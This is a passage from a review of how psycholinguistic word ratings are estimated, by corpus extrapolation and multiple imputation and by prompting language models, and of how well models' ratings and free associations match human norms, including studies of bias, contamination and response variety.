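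Adding frequency to the analysis as a control would expose this artefact. This control works less well when nobody has measured the leaked property, or when the frequency counts are inaccurate. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers (2016), in *Corpus Linguistics*, give the example of research on whether people recognise emotional words faster than neutral ones. Non-fiction seldom deals with emotional situations, so counts from non-fiction make emotional words look rarer than they are in people's experience, and people then seem to recognise them surprisingly fast. Counts from song lyrics would produce the opposite error. The choice of corpus could therefore create a false effect of emotion or hide a real one.

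Using extrapolated ratings to explain behaviour also risks circularity. Suppose a researcher extrapolates age of acquisition from embeddings and finds that it predicts response times. This wouldn't show that words learned early have a lasting advantage. Embeddings and a reader's experience of the language both reflect which words occur together and how often, so the extrapolated scores might predict response times even if the age of learning plays no part. This is a serious problem when the aim is to explain people's behaviour, but not when it is only to predict it. Brysbaert and colleagues note that researchers can use corpus data to predict how people process words whatever the causal structure behind the correlation.

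Compressing the extremes also changes how many words fall into a category. If the human ratings of 1,000 words follow a bell curve, and a word counts as negative when its rating is more than one standard deviation below the mean, then 159 words are negative. A proxy that correlates at .80 with these ratings and makes the best possible predictions on the same scale has only 80 percent of their spread, so it puts just 106 words below the same cut-off. Only about 75 of these are among the 159. The proxy therefore misses more than half of the negative words, and nearly three in ten of the words it selects are not negative by the human ratings.

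Shifting the cut-off until the proxy also selects 159 words would still leave many wrong words in the selection. Splitting words into two halves is easier. Bestgen and Vincze did this for valence with 77 percent accuracy, which rose to 84 percent when they removed the quarter of words that people had rated most neutral. That gain helps little with unrated words, because nobody yet knows which of them people would find neutral.

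### Errors that fall on particular words

An overall correlation also reveals little about how the errors are spread. A proxy could match the human ratings of 1,000 words perfectly except for placing 20 words three points too low. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 and the 20 words are otherwise typical, the correlation would still be .95. But anyone who compared those 20 words with the rest would find a three-point difference that is absent from the human ratings.

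Text-based errors do cluster like this. Averaging neighbours can give a word the valence of its topic, as it did with *innocent* and *debt*, so a study of words about crime, debt or disaster would contain many errors of the same kind. The problem also affects concreteness. People rated *human* as highly concrete (6.14 out of 7), but Bestgen and Vincze's estimate was 3.24 because the word often occurs in abstract phrases such as *human dignity*.

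Models trained directly on human judgements avoid some of these mistakes but can carry their raters' biases instead. One example is the Polish sentiment model from Plisiecki's thesis. The laboratory that built the model also audited it, in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 Polish social-media texts, most of them political, with five students rating each text. The instructions asked them to rate the emotion in the text, not their own reaction to it. A transformer fine-tuned on these labels reached a correlation of .87 for valence on texts it had not seen, which most researchers would consider very good.

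For the audit, the team gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then in neutral and political sentences, and recorded the predicted valence on a scale from 0 to 100. A name on its own should be roughly neutral, but scores for names alone ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from the governing right-wing coalition scored lowest. After adjustment for gender, names from the four opposition groups scored between 3.0 and 6.2 points higher. Party and gender together explained about two thirds of the variance for names alone and for political sentences, and 52 percent for neutral sentences.

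These percentages are less precise than they look. The regressions had only 22 cases and five predictors, and five random predictors would explain about 24 percent of the variance on average. The sample also included only two women. Even so, when Plisiecki and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, they rarely obtained results as strong as the real ones (*p* = .008 for names alone, .049 for neutral sentences and .018 for political ones). Public trust in each politician did not account for the pattern.

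To find the source of the bias, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6 percent of the training set, and trained the model again. The variance explained fell to 42 percent for names, 22 percent for neutral sentences and 10 percent for political sentences. This is good evidence that much of the bias came from those texts, but weaker evidence that it came from the students' opinions, because removing a text removes both what the writer said and how the students labelled it. They reply that the average valence of the texts about a politician did not explain the model's scores. But that average comes from the same students' labels, so it can't cleanly distinguish texts that were hostile from texts that the students read as hostile.

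The students' politics only partly fit the explanation. Fifteen of them answered a short questionnaire five months later. All supported the freedom of gay and lesbian people to live as they wish, but they were divided on whether the government should reduce income differences. If progressive views had caused the bias, the far-right Konfederacja should have scored lower than the left-wing opposition, but it did not. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the students may have disliked the government more than they favoured any one ideology.

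The bias is small for a single text, where inserting a politician's name changes the score by at most about 6 points, or half a standard deviation. It is a larger problem for research that compares parties, because the errors all point in the same direction and don't average out. The difference between parties was about one and a half times the spread within them. A researcher who used the model to compare how warmly people discuss each party's politicians would partly be measuring the model's bias.

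The correlation of .87 could not have revealed this. The same group of students labelled the training texts and the test texts, so any prejudice they shared affected both sets of labels, and a model that reproduced it would score higher. Collecting more labels from the same students would not help.

Plisiecki and colleagues recommend considering word lists instead, since people rate the words one at a time, outside any political context, and researchers can inspect the ratings for bias. However, word lists are far less accurate. A follow-up study, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, repeats the test with the politicians' names on a model that receives only each word's emotional values, not the word itself, and combines them along the grammatical links in the sentence. According to Plisiecki, this model is nearly as accurate as a transformer and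 significantly less biased.

### Unrated words as missing data

Researchers who want to avoid extrapolation usually analyse only the words that people have rated. Snefjella and Blank, in *Computational Estimation of Lexical Semantic Norms*, argue that this is also a mistake. An English speaker knows about 40,000 words, but for most of the 118 properties they surveyed, people have rated only 1,000 to 10,000. A study that needs ratings for several properties has to drop every word that is missing any of them.

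Snefjella and Blank show that rated words are not a random sample of the vocabulary, so dropping unrated words can bias results as well as lose data. An effect found among rated words may be stronger, weaker or absent in the language as a whole. The same selection can make extrapolation look more accurate in tests than it is, as Plisiecki and Sobieszek's new ratings of Polish words suggested.

Snefjella and Blank don't conclude that researchers should stop using estimates. They think extrapolation is a missing-data problem, in which the goal is to reach the right conclusion from an incomplete table, but that the usual approach treats it as a prediction problem, in which the goal is to get as close as possible to each missing rating. They see three faults in the usual approach. It leads to overconfidence, because the analysis treats each estimate as if someone had measured it. It can bias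 the results, especially for curved relationships and for interactions, where the effect of one property depends on another. It also wastes information, for instance by ignoring gaps in the response times themselves.

Their remedy is multiple imputation, which statisticians developed for surveys with unanswered questions. The program fills each gap with a prediction plus a random amount that reflects how uncertain the prediction is. It does this several times, so that each completed table contains slightly different values for the missing ratings. The researcher runs the same analysis on every table and averages the results. The variance of the combined estimate is

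W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average variance within a table, B is the variance of the results between tables, and m is the number of tables. Suppose that five tables give effects of .10, .13, .16, .19 and .22, each with a standard error of .04. (These numbers are invented.) The average is .16. W is .04², or .0016, and B is .00225, so the total is .0016 + 1.2 × .00225 = .0043, which makes the standard error about .066. A researcher who used a single table and got .16 would report an effect four times its standard error. Taking the uncertainty of the missing ratings into account, it is only about 2.4 times as large.

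The predictions also have to use every variable in the planned analysis, including the outcome. Leaving out response times means assuming that they add no further information about a missing rating, which can distort the relationship under study. The random part of each imputed value keeps this use of the outcome from exaggerating the relationship. Snefjella and Blank also use a version that fits the imputed values to the form of the final analysis, so that imputation can preserve an interaction.

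They tried this on a theory about danger and usefulness. The theory predicts that usefulness speeds up people's recognition of harmless words and slows their recognition of dangerous ones. They analysed lexical decision times from a large online study in three ways:

| Treatment of unrated words | Interaction between danger and usefulness |
|---|---|
| left out | weak, not significant |
| ordinary extrapolation | reversed, not significant |
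| multiple imputation | in the predicted direction |

So the treatment of the unrated words changed the answer. This doesn't prove that the third answer is correct, because the theory it agrees with could be wrong and the reversed effect was too weak to count as a finding. Simulations are better evidence because the researcher knows the true effect. In Snefjella and Blank's simulations, multiple imputation removed the bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

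The longer paper, *Semantic Norm Extrapolation is a Missing Data Problem*, argues that analyses based on ordinary extrapolation should be expected to be "biased and anti-conservative", meaning that researchers will report effects too readily. It also recommends extrapolation as the default method, provided that researchers treat it as a missing data problem. But multiple imputation can give nonsensical or misleading results when people apply it without care, as Stef van Buuren warns in the textbook section *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts*. In its standard form, it assumes that the available data account for why some ratings are missing. If researchers avoided rating certain words for a reason the data don't capture, the imputed values will be wrong. Multiple imputation also can't remove a bias that the raters share.

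### Where estimates are useful anyway

In some uses, errors do little harm. If a program only suggests words for people to rate, its wrong suggestions waste some of the raters' time but never reach the experiment. Plisiecki's thesis includes a procedure called stimuli descent, which searches for pairs of words that are similar in meaning but differ on the chosen scale. This avoids the slow work of finding such pairs by hand, and a few raters can quickly check the finished list.

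Researchers can also use corpus measures to find faults in materials that people have already chosen. Brysbaert and colleagues checked the materials from a published experiment on whether a related word, such as *wing*, helps people recognise a target, such as *bird*. Word vectors confirmed that the related words were much closer to their targets than the unrelated ones, with average distances of .50 and .84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other databases showed that two of the targets, *cup* and *lance*, occur mostly as names, and that the unrelated words resembled other words less in spelling than the related ones did. These faults did not ruin the experiment, but an experimenter could have fixed them beforehand with almost no effort.

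Using estimates to flag odd ratings is equally safe, since a large disagreement only prompts someone to check the rating again. Bestgen and Vincze suggest also computing estimates from several corpora, treating each corpus like a rater, and flagging words whose estimates conflict. They think estimates could also reduce the number of human raters a study needs, as automatic scoring already does for essays.

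The need for estimated ratings is greatest in languages without norms. There are about 7,000 languages, and in 2016 only a few, such as English, Dutch and Spanish, had ratings for thousands of words. Brysbaert and two colleagues had doubted the usefulness of extrapolated ratings a year earlier, but by then the three were more hopeful. They thought that a small rating study might be enough to estimate values for every word in a language, and that such measures "may soon replace the need for large-scale human ratings". They added that the approach needed more validation, ideally by comparing the estimates with human ratings of thousands of words. Languages without norms don't have those ratings, so estimates for them are the hardest to check.

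## Do language models rate words as people do?

Researchers can now estimate ratings more directly by giving a language model the instructions that human raters received and recording the number it produces. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) was an early test of this idea. If the model's answers were humanlike enough, researchers could extend a small set of human norms to more words, scales and contexts at a much lower cost.

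### How a model produces a rating

Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, followed what is now the usual procedure. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the concreteness of 62,889 English expressions, such as *bird watcher*, that people had already rated, sending each expression in a separate query. The prompt asked for a rating from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), gave three example words for each end of the scale, and told the model to answer only with a number. The instructions given to the human raters were 363 words long, too long to repeat for every expression, and the shorter prompt gave the best results.

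A language model works by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. The simplest rating is the number with the highest probability. For *shoot a film*, GPT-4o gave 4 a probability of .646, 3 a probability of .346, 5 a probability of .006 and 2 a probability of .001, so the simple rating is 4. Researchers can also weight each number by its probability:

(2 × .001 + 3 × .346 + 4 × .646 + 5 × .006) / .999 = 3.66

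The .999 is the sum of the rounded probabilities. This weighted mean correlated with the human ratings at .81, compared with .80 for the single answer. The gain is small, but the weighted mean also separates expressions that would otherwise tie at 4. Asking for decimals is less reliable. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) report in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to the method, that GPT-4o tended to give whole numbers even when the instructions allowed decimals.

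The human ratings had a reliability of .84, which allows a correlation of up to .92. The model's ratings correlated with them at .81, which Martínez and colleagues considered close to the maximum because they compared it with the reliability itself. Corrected for noise in the human ratings, the correlation is about .89, which still leaves about a fifth of the consistent differences between expressions unexplained.

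The guide recommends a new query for every word, because words earlier in a list can affect later ratings. Human raters also see lists, so Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, gave models lists of 78 words, repeated this ten times with the words reshuffled, and averaged the ratings. They obtained higher correlations than Trott had with single-word queries. Averaging over ten lists may have helped, but the two studies also used different words.

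Extrapolation starts from rated words, whereas a prompted model needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples. It can also rate a particular sense of a word, such as *chicken (animal)*, or a whole phrase. GPT-4o gave *a golden key can open any door* a concreteness of 2, close to the human rating of 1. For 486 common idioms, its ratings correlated with people's at only .56, partly because most idioms are abstract and so differ little in concreteness. The model did not seem to rate the idioms by their literal meanings, since its rating was too low in nine of the ten cases where it was wrong by more than 1.75 points. Pissani and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to metaphors.

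### Evaluation, potency and activity

*Affective connotations according to LLMs*, by Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), is the closest modern counterpart to Osgood's work. They asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 to rate the connotations of words for social identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in American English, French and German. They then compared the results with ratings from people in the United States, France and Germany.

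The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones but tended to be too extreme. In the earlier invented example, *thunderstorm* and *lullaby* were 6.0 apart in the space of evaluation, potency and activity. If a model multiplied each human rating by 1.25, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with people's, but the distance would grow to 7.5.

The relations between the dimensions also resembled the human ones only loosely. This can happen even when a model does well on each dimension separately. Suppose that people's ratings of evaluation and potency correlate at .30, and that a model's ratings correlate with people's at .90 on both dimensions. (These numbers are invented.) If the model's errors are unrelated to people's ratings, its own evaluation and potency ratings will correlate at

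.90 × .90 × .30 + (1 − .90²) × *e* = .24 + .19*e*

where *e* is the correlation between its errors on the two dimensions. If the model overrates the potency of exactly those words whose goodness it overrates, *e* is 1 and the correlation is .43. If the errors run in opposite directions, it is .05. A sociologist who wanted to know whether people see powerful groups as good could therefore get a badly wrong answer from ratings that pass every test of a single scale.

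Combs and colleagues also found that the models tended to do better in English, although this varied with the dimension and the kind of word. The advantage in English is unfortunate because English already has more human ratings than almost any other language.

The conference paper *Cultura Ignota* (2026) compares ratings of evaluation, potency and activity from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini, collected in 2026, with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. It concludes that the models' ratings are culturally distinct from those of every human group. This is compatible with a strong correlation between model and human ratings, because ratings can correlate strongly with a culture's and still differ from them consistently. The human ratings date from 1980 to 2015, so some of the difference may reflect changes in how people see these words.

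### Valence and arousal against several human norms

Several large sets of human norms cover valence and arousal for the same English words, so researchers can check whether a model agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other. Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the words in the 13,915-word norms and compared its answers with three sets of human data: those norms, the Glasgow norms, which cover about 5,500 words, and a set in which people picked out the most and least pleasant or exciting words instead of rating each one.

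| Correlation between | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 13,915-word norms and Glasgow norms | .92 | .61 |
| 13,915-word norms and most–least choices | .86 | .68 |
| Glasgow norms and most–least choices | .90 | .54 |
| GPT-4o and 13,915-word norms | .90 | .74 |
| GPT-4o and Glasgow norms | .93 | .56 |
| GPT-4o and most–least choices | .87 | .81 |

GPT-4o's arousal ratings correlated more strongly with the 13,915-word norms than the Glasgow norms did. Noise in both sets of human norms lowers the correlation between them, so this result doesn't mean that the model rates arousal better than people do.

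One can estimate how well the model matches what two human norms have in common. Assuming that the norms measure the same thing and that their errors are independent of each other and of the model's, this is the square root of the model's two correlations multiplied together and divided by the correlation between the norms. For valence in the 13,915-word and Glasgow norms, that gives

√(.90 × .93 / .92) = .95

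The other two pairs of norms also give .95 for valence. For arousal, the three pairs give .82, .94 and .92. These figures are rough, because the norms don't cover exactly the same words and the raters didn't all do the same task. They suggest that noise and differences between the human norms explain much, but not all, of the model's poor results on arousal.

GPT-4o also did well against models trained on human ratings. Plisiecki and Sobieszek fine-tuned a transformer on the 13,915-word norms, and its estimates correlated with the other two sets at .91 and .86 for valence and .60 and .69 for arousal. GPT-4o, with only a few example words in its prompt, did slightly better on valence, slightly worse on Glasgow arousal and much better on the arousal choices.

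### Ratings of the senses

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on seven scales from the Glasgow norms and six from the Lancaster norms. The Lancaster scales record how strongly people experience a word's meaning through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The models agreed with people fairly well on arousal, valence, concreteness, familiarity and imageability (how easily a word evokes a mental picture). They did worse on dominance and on whether a word seems masculine or feminine, and much worse on the senses. People rated *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Google's much smaller Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01.

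Having no body and learning about lemons only from text can't fully explain why language models rate words differently from people. Models that can also process images were no better at the visual ratings than the others. In Kello and colleagues' tests, agreement with people on the senses was highest for taste, which none of the models had ever experienced, and lowest for sight.

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked two GPT-4o models and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to rate 695 English words that children learn early, on 21 features. All four models agreed closely with people on how easily the human body can interact with a thing, with rank correlations above .82. Agreement on concreteness and imageability reached the same level. Text evidently contains much information about what people can touch and handle.

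Agreement was poor for arousal (below .45) and for iconicity, which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as with *zigzag*. People rated iconicity after saying the word aloud, which a text model can't do. The low figure for arousal is harder to interpret, since Martínez and colleagues obtained .56 to .81 from one of the same models. Words that small children know may differ little in arousal, which would lower the correlation. Hagihara and Miyazawa also used a different procedure. They put all 695 words into a single prompt, repeated this ten times with the words shuffled, and averaged the results.

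### The same order, different numbers

Models can rank words in nearly the same order as people do and still give them quite different ratings. Martínez and colleagues found that GPT-4o's concreteness ratings were more extreme than people's and clustered around whole numbers. Its arousal ratings were more spread out than those in the 13,915-word norms and closer to the calm end of the scale.

Conde, González and colleagues give an example with two words on a concreteness scale from 1 to 7:

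| Rater | *bicycle* | *bid* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.81 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 7.00 | 2.96 | 4.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.73 | 4.50 | 0.23 |

The human, GPT-4o and small Llama model ratings all put the words in the same order. But a researcher looking for clearly concrete words would accept *bicycle* based on the human or GPT-4o ratings and reject it based on the Llama ratings.

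Hagihara and Miyazawa measured such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each set of ratings uses each part of the scale and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how easily an adult's body can interact with a thing had a rank correlation of .83 with people's ratings but a divergence of .39, one of the study's examples of a large mismatch despite a high correlation.

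Martínez and colleagues suggest using the ranks of GPT-4o's ratings instead of the ratings themselves. Ranks work well for picking out the 100 most concrete words, but a researcher can't use them to count the negative words in a text, because that count depends on where people would place the neutral point. Ranks also don't preserve the size of the differences, so two words with nearly identical ratings can end up as far apart in rank as two with clearly different ratings.

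Agreement can also vary by word type. People rated *in* and *more* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, whereas the models gave nearly all function words low ratings. Averaged over the features and models in Hagihara and Miyazawa's study, the correlation with people was .13 lower for function words than for nouns, and .21 lower than for verbs and adjectives. An overall correlation for concreteness partly hides this difference, because rating *spoon* above *of* raises the correlation even if the model cannot distinguish one function word from another.

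### Would a study reach the same result?

Hagihara and Miyazawa also used the ratings in the kind of analysis researchers want them for. They correlated the human ratings of each feature, and then the models' ratings, with the age at which half of children say each word, as estimated from parents' reports.

| Feature | Human ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −.29 | −.24 | – |
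| Association with babies | −.29 | −.52 | – |
| Arousal | −.03 | −.25 | +.25 |

(Dashes mark figures not given in the study's text.) For concreteness, the model's ratings and the human ratings both suggest that children tend to learn concrete words earlier. For arousal, the human ratings show no relation with age, while GPT-4o's ratings suggest that children learn exciting words earlier and GPT-4o-mini's suggest that they learn them later. A researcher who chose the cheaper GPT-4o-mini over GPT-4o could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about arousal.

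Human and GPT-4o ratings of how strongly words are associated with babies correlate with age in the same direction, but the correlation is weaker for the human ratings. Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that the human ratings may be noisier, which would weaken their correlation. For noise alone to explain a drop from .52 to .29, the reliability of the human ratings would have to be about (.29/.52)², or .31, even if GPT-4o's ratings contained no error. That would be very low for a published norm. Another possibility is that GPT-4o's ratings partly reflect information about which words children say first, which would strengthen their correlation with age.

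The Llama models were closer to people in this analysis. The 70-billion-parameter version best reproduced the pattern of correlations with age across the 21 features, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter version, so a larger model is not always the better substitute for human raters.

### Fine-tuning on a few thousand ratings

Researchers can often improve a model's ratings by fine-tuning it on human ones. Conde, Grandury and colleagues tested this with familiarity ratings for 2,545 English words that appear in two older sets of norms. Without fine-tuning, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of .8 with people's. After fine-tuning on some of the words, the correlation was .9 on words held back for testing.

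The benefit of fine-tuning varies by language and scale. The guide describes a Spanish study in which GPT's estimates of when people learned a word agreed less with human ratings than those ratings agreed with each other. Fine-tuning on 2,000 ratings closed that gap, even for words outside the fine-tuning data. A similar study in English found little improvement. A model fine-tuned on English familiarity ratings gave progressively worse results in Spanish, German and Dutch.

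Calibrating a model on human ratings does not always clearly improve its own ratings. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models human ratings for 10 to 50 percent of the words and tested them on the rest, but found no clear improvement.

Fine-tuning a model is closer to extrapolation than prompting one, because a fine-tuned model learns from rated words and applies what it learned to others. It can therefore pick up biases that the raters share, as the Polish sentiment model did. The guide's last step is to estimate ratings for words that nobody has rated, but the guide also advises researchers not to rely on model ratings for words that lack human ratings.

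### Have the models already seen the norms?

Published norms are online, so a language model's training text may include them. Researchers call this contamination. A model that had memorised the 13,915-word norms would agree with them very closely, but its score would not measure how well it rates other words.

Kello and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in language models' ratings of 390 words on 11 scales. About half of the more advanced models' correlations with human ratings were above .9. The prompts invited decimals so that a model could reproduce the published averages, which have two or more decimal places. None did, and the answers were mostly whole or half numbers. This rules out exact copying but not a looser influence, since a model that only roughly retained the published rating of 6.81 for *bicycle* might well answer 7.

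The pattern across scales is better evidence against memorisation. Agreement was weakest for arousal, dominance and humour, and it tended to be lower on scales where human raters disagreed more. A model that had memorised the ratings would reproduce their noise too, so it should match the arousal ratings as closely as the valence ratings. The poor results on the Lancaster norms are also evidence against memorisation, because those norms were public too and cover almost 40,000 words.

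Kello and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding words affect the models' ratings. They rearranged the original Lancaster lists so that each list contained words with similar human ratings for sight, or for involvement of the mouth, and they added example words with the highest ratings. Averaged over four models, the correlation with human ratings rose from .35 to .61 for sight and from .46 to .59 for the mouth. They argue that simple recall shouldn't depend on a word's neighbours, which seems right. But the gain is hard to use, because the sorted lists gave the models hints about the answers, and words without human ratings can't be sorted this way.

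In the last experiment, they asked the models to estimate how many milliseconds people take to begin reading each word aloud. Such times have been published for decades, so memorisation should have helped. The models' estimates explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variance in the human times, while four simple properties of the words, including length and frequency, explained 34 percent. The estimates depended too much on length and did not reflect the effect of a word's first sound.

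These results make wholesale memorisation unlikely, but they don't show how much any exposure to published ratings during training might raise the scores. The cleanest test is to collect ratings for words that have no published ratings. New ratings of already rated words are less useful, because they will resemble the published ones, which may be in the model's training text. Conde, Grandury and colleagues also recommend fully open models, whose training text researchers can search. Methods for detecting contamination in closed models can miss it.

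The guide describes one check with new ratings. Researchers chose 100 words with widely varying valence estimates and 100 with widely varying arousal estimates, and had about 20 people rate each set. The estimates correlated with the new ratings at more than .9. The wide range inflates this figure. If the chosen words are twice as spread out as the full list and the model's typical error stays the same, a correlation of .74 becomes

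(2 × .74) / √(1 − .74² + 2² × .74²) = .91

A correlation above .9 for arousal is therefore compatible with the .74 that GPT-4o reached on the 13,915-word norms. The check is evidence that the model can tell calm words from exciting ones, but weaker evidence of how it would rank a random sample of words.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Language models match human ratings well on valence and concreteness, as earlier text-based methods did, and less well on arousal and dominance. Disagreement between raters partly explains the weaker results on arousal for both kinds of method. Kello and colleagues suggest that unclear instructions also contribute. For example, the definition of dominance did not specify who or what is dominant.

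According to the guide, Trott found that GPT-4 overrated the similarity of antonyms, as older methods based on word vectors do. It also did particularly badly at rating the similarity of concrete words, although concreteness is one of the scales that models rate best.

Averaging the ratings of a word's neighbours finds too few extreme words, whereas GPT-4o and the other models that Combs and colleagues tested tend to exaggerate ratings and so are likely to find too many. A researcher who replaced older estimates with model ratings could therefore count more strongly negative words in the same text, even if people felt no differently about it.

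Most of these tests used models from 2024. Newer models may do better, but improvement on other tasks doesn't guarantee better ratings. Conde, Grandury and colleagues got worse ratings from GPT-4.5 than from the older GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and found no clear advantage for models trained to reason step by step. An update to the same model can also change its ratings slightly, so they recommend recording the exact version and checking its output against human ratings every time.

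## Can one model asked many times stand in for many people?

The tests in the previous section mostly compared averages, and a model can match an average without reproducing any of the disagreement among raters. Free association is a harder test because an association norm records how many people gave each response. A single model could in principle pass by giving each response to *beach* a probability equal to the share of people who give it. Its answers to 100 separate queries would then look much like the answers of 100 people. Researchers have tested how closely models' probabilities match these shares.

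### A hundred answers to every cue

In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues gave the Small World of Words cues to Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue, with *water, beach, sun* as an example response to *sea*. They repeated the prompt 100 times for each cue, to match the 100 people who had answered each cue in the human norms. After cleaning, 11,545 cues remained.

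| Respondents | Different responses, all cues | Different links per cue | Share of human links also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 101 | – |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 67 | 30% |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 36 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku | 15,275 | 7 | 16% |

The third column shows the average number of different cue–response links per cue. The last column leaves out links that occurred only once and words missing from either network.

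Llama 3 gave almost as many different responses as people did, but many of them differed from the human ones. Nearly half the words in its filtered network were absent from the human network, and it missed 70 percent of the human links. Some of the models' answers were also nonsense. Mistral often answered with *input*, *output* or *association*, words that probably came from the prompt. Such mistakes raise the count of different responses. But a second group of 100 people would also miss some of the first group's links, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge how bad it is that Llama 3 reproduced only 30 percent.

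Abramski and colleagues validated the norms with semantic priming. People recognise *nurse* as a word faster after *doctor* than after an unrelated word such as *doctrine*. To simulate this, a program activates the first word in the association network, lets the activation spread along the links, with more flowing through the stronger ones, and measures how much reaches the second word. For 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, more activation reached the target from the related prime in all four networks. More activation also went with faster responses from people, with correlations between activation and response time of −.63 for the human network, −.62 for Mistral, −.61 for Llama 3 and −.66 for Haiku.

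This shows that the models' associations contain sensible links, but the test was too easy to show much else. Across the four networks, the effect sizes for the difference between related and unrelated primes ranged from .859 to .870, and the maximum possible with 50 pairs is about .870. Haiku had the highest correlation with response times but by far the least variety, so good results on this test are not evidence that a model reproduces the range of human answers.

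### Can a higher temperature supply the variety?

A setting called temperature partly determines how varied a model's answers are. Before choosing an answer, the program raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives *sand* a probability of .80 and *sun* .20. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 2 they become .67 and .33, and at 0.3 they become .99 and .01.

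Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) point out in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* that the low variety in Abramski and colleagues' norms is hard to interpret because they did not report the temperature they used. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore collected new associations from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B at four temperatures, again with 100 repetitions per cue, and analysed the first responses to 490 cues.

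For *beach*, people gave 30 different first responses. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4 and Qwen gave 1. Qwen's only response was *sand*, which 47 percent of people gave. Used as a norm, Qwen's data would have the right top response, but its strength would be more than twice the human figure, and the other 29 human responses would have a strength of zero.

Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how typical the answers were. They took a response's associative strength among people, subtracted the average strength of all the human responses to that cue, and divided by the standard deviation of those strengths. With 30 different responses to *beach*, the average strength is 1/30, or 3.3 percent, so a common response like *sand* scores very high. A response that nobody gave scores below zero. They then averaged the scores of all 100 answers.

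| Respondents | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

A good substitute would match the human figures in both columns, and no model did. Qwen's typicality of 2.56 is too high because people often give uncommon responses and Qwen rarely does. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical participant. Raising the temperature made Mistral's answers almost as varied as people's, but less like the answers people give. Over all 490 cues, Mistral at a temperature of 2 produced 9,749 different first responses, slightly more than the 9,175 from people. A researcher could therefore adjust the temperature until the counts matched and still get different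 words from the ones people give.

They suggest that larger models behave more like one typical person and smaller ones more like a group. But the three models come from three different companies, so the effect of size is hard to separate from differences in training. Larger commercial models might also behave differently from Qwen.

In other ways the models resembled people: both tended to answer rare cues with more common words and abstract cues with more concrete ones. These are average tendencies, which a model can reproduce with very few answers. But Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave fewer different responses to concrete cues than to abstract ones, while the models did not.

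### Good relatedness, little variety

Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, tested two larger models, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They matched each call to a real participant and told the model that person's age, gender, education, dialect and location. They made more than a million calls per model to simulate every answer by a native speaker in the English Small World of Words data.

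They first computed how related pairs of words are using the random walk over associations, which counts indirect routes between words as well as direct ones. On all three sets of human similarity judgements, scores from GPT-4o's associations matched the judgements about as well as scores from human associations did. Scores from Llama's associations did so on one set. For this purpose, a researcher could have used GPT-4o's associations in place of people's.

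Its answers were much less varied, however. Xiao and colleagues measured variety with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of answers that a response received. If eight responses are equally common, the entropy is 3 bits, and if everyone gives the same response, it is 0. Each bit less halves the number of equally common responses that would give the same entropy. GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits lower than people's and Llama's was 2.91 bits lower, which corresponds to about seven times fewer responses. This was despite the many different participants described in the prompts.

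These two results are compatible because the random walk can partly make up for missing responses, as it did in De Deyne and colleagues' tests on human data. Two words can be connected by many routes, so a few strong links per cue may be enough to place them near each other. A researcher who needs weak associates of *beach* for a memory experiment would still find almost none in such data.

Xiao and colleagues used a harder test than the priming simulation. They counted how often each word occurred as a response to any cue and correlated the counts with how quickly people recognise words, read them aloud and judge their meaning. Counts from GPT-4o and Llama predicted these times, but less well than counts from people. GPT-4o shared 54 of its 100 most common responses with people, and Llama shared 43. *Sex* was more prominent among people's responses and *computer* among the models'.

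### Associations to emotional words

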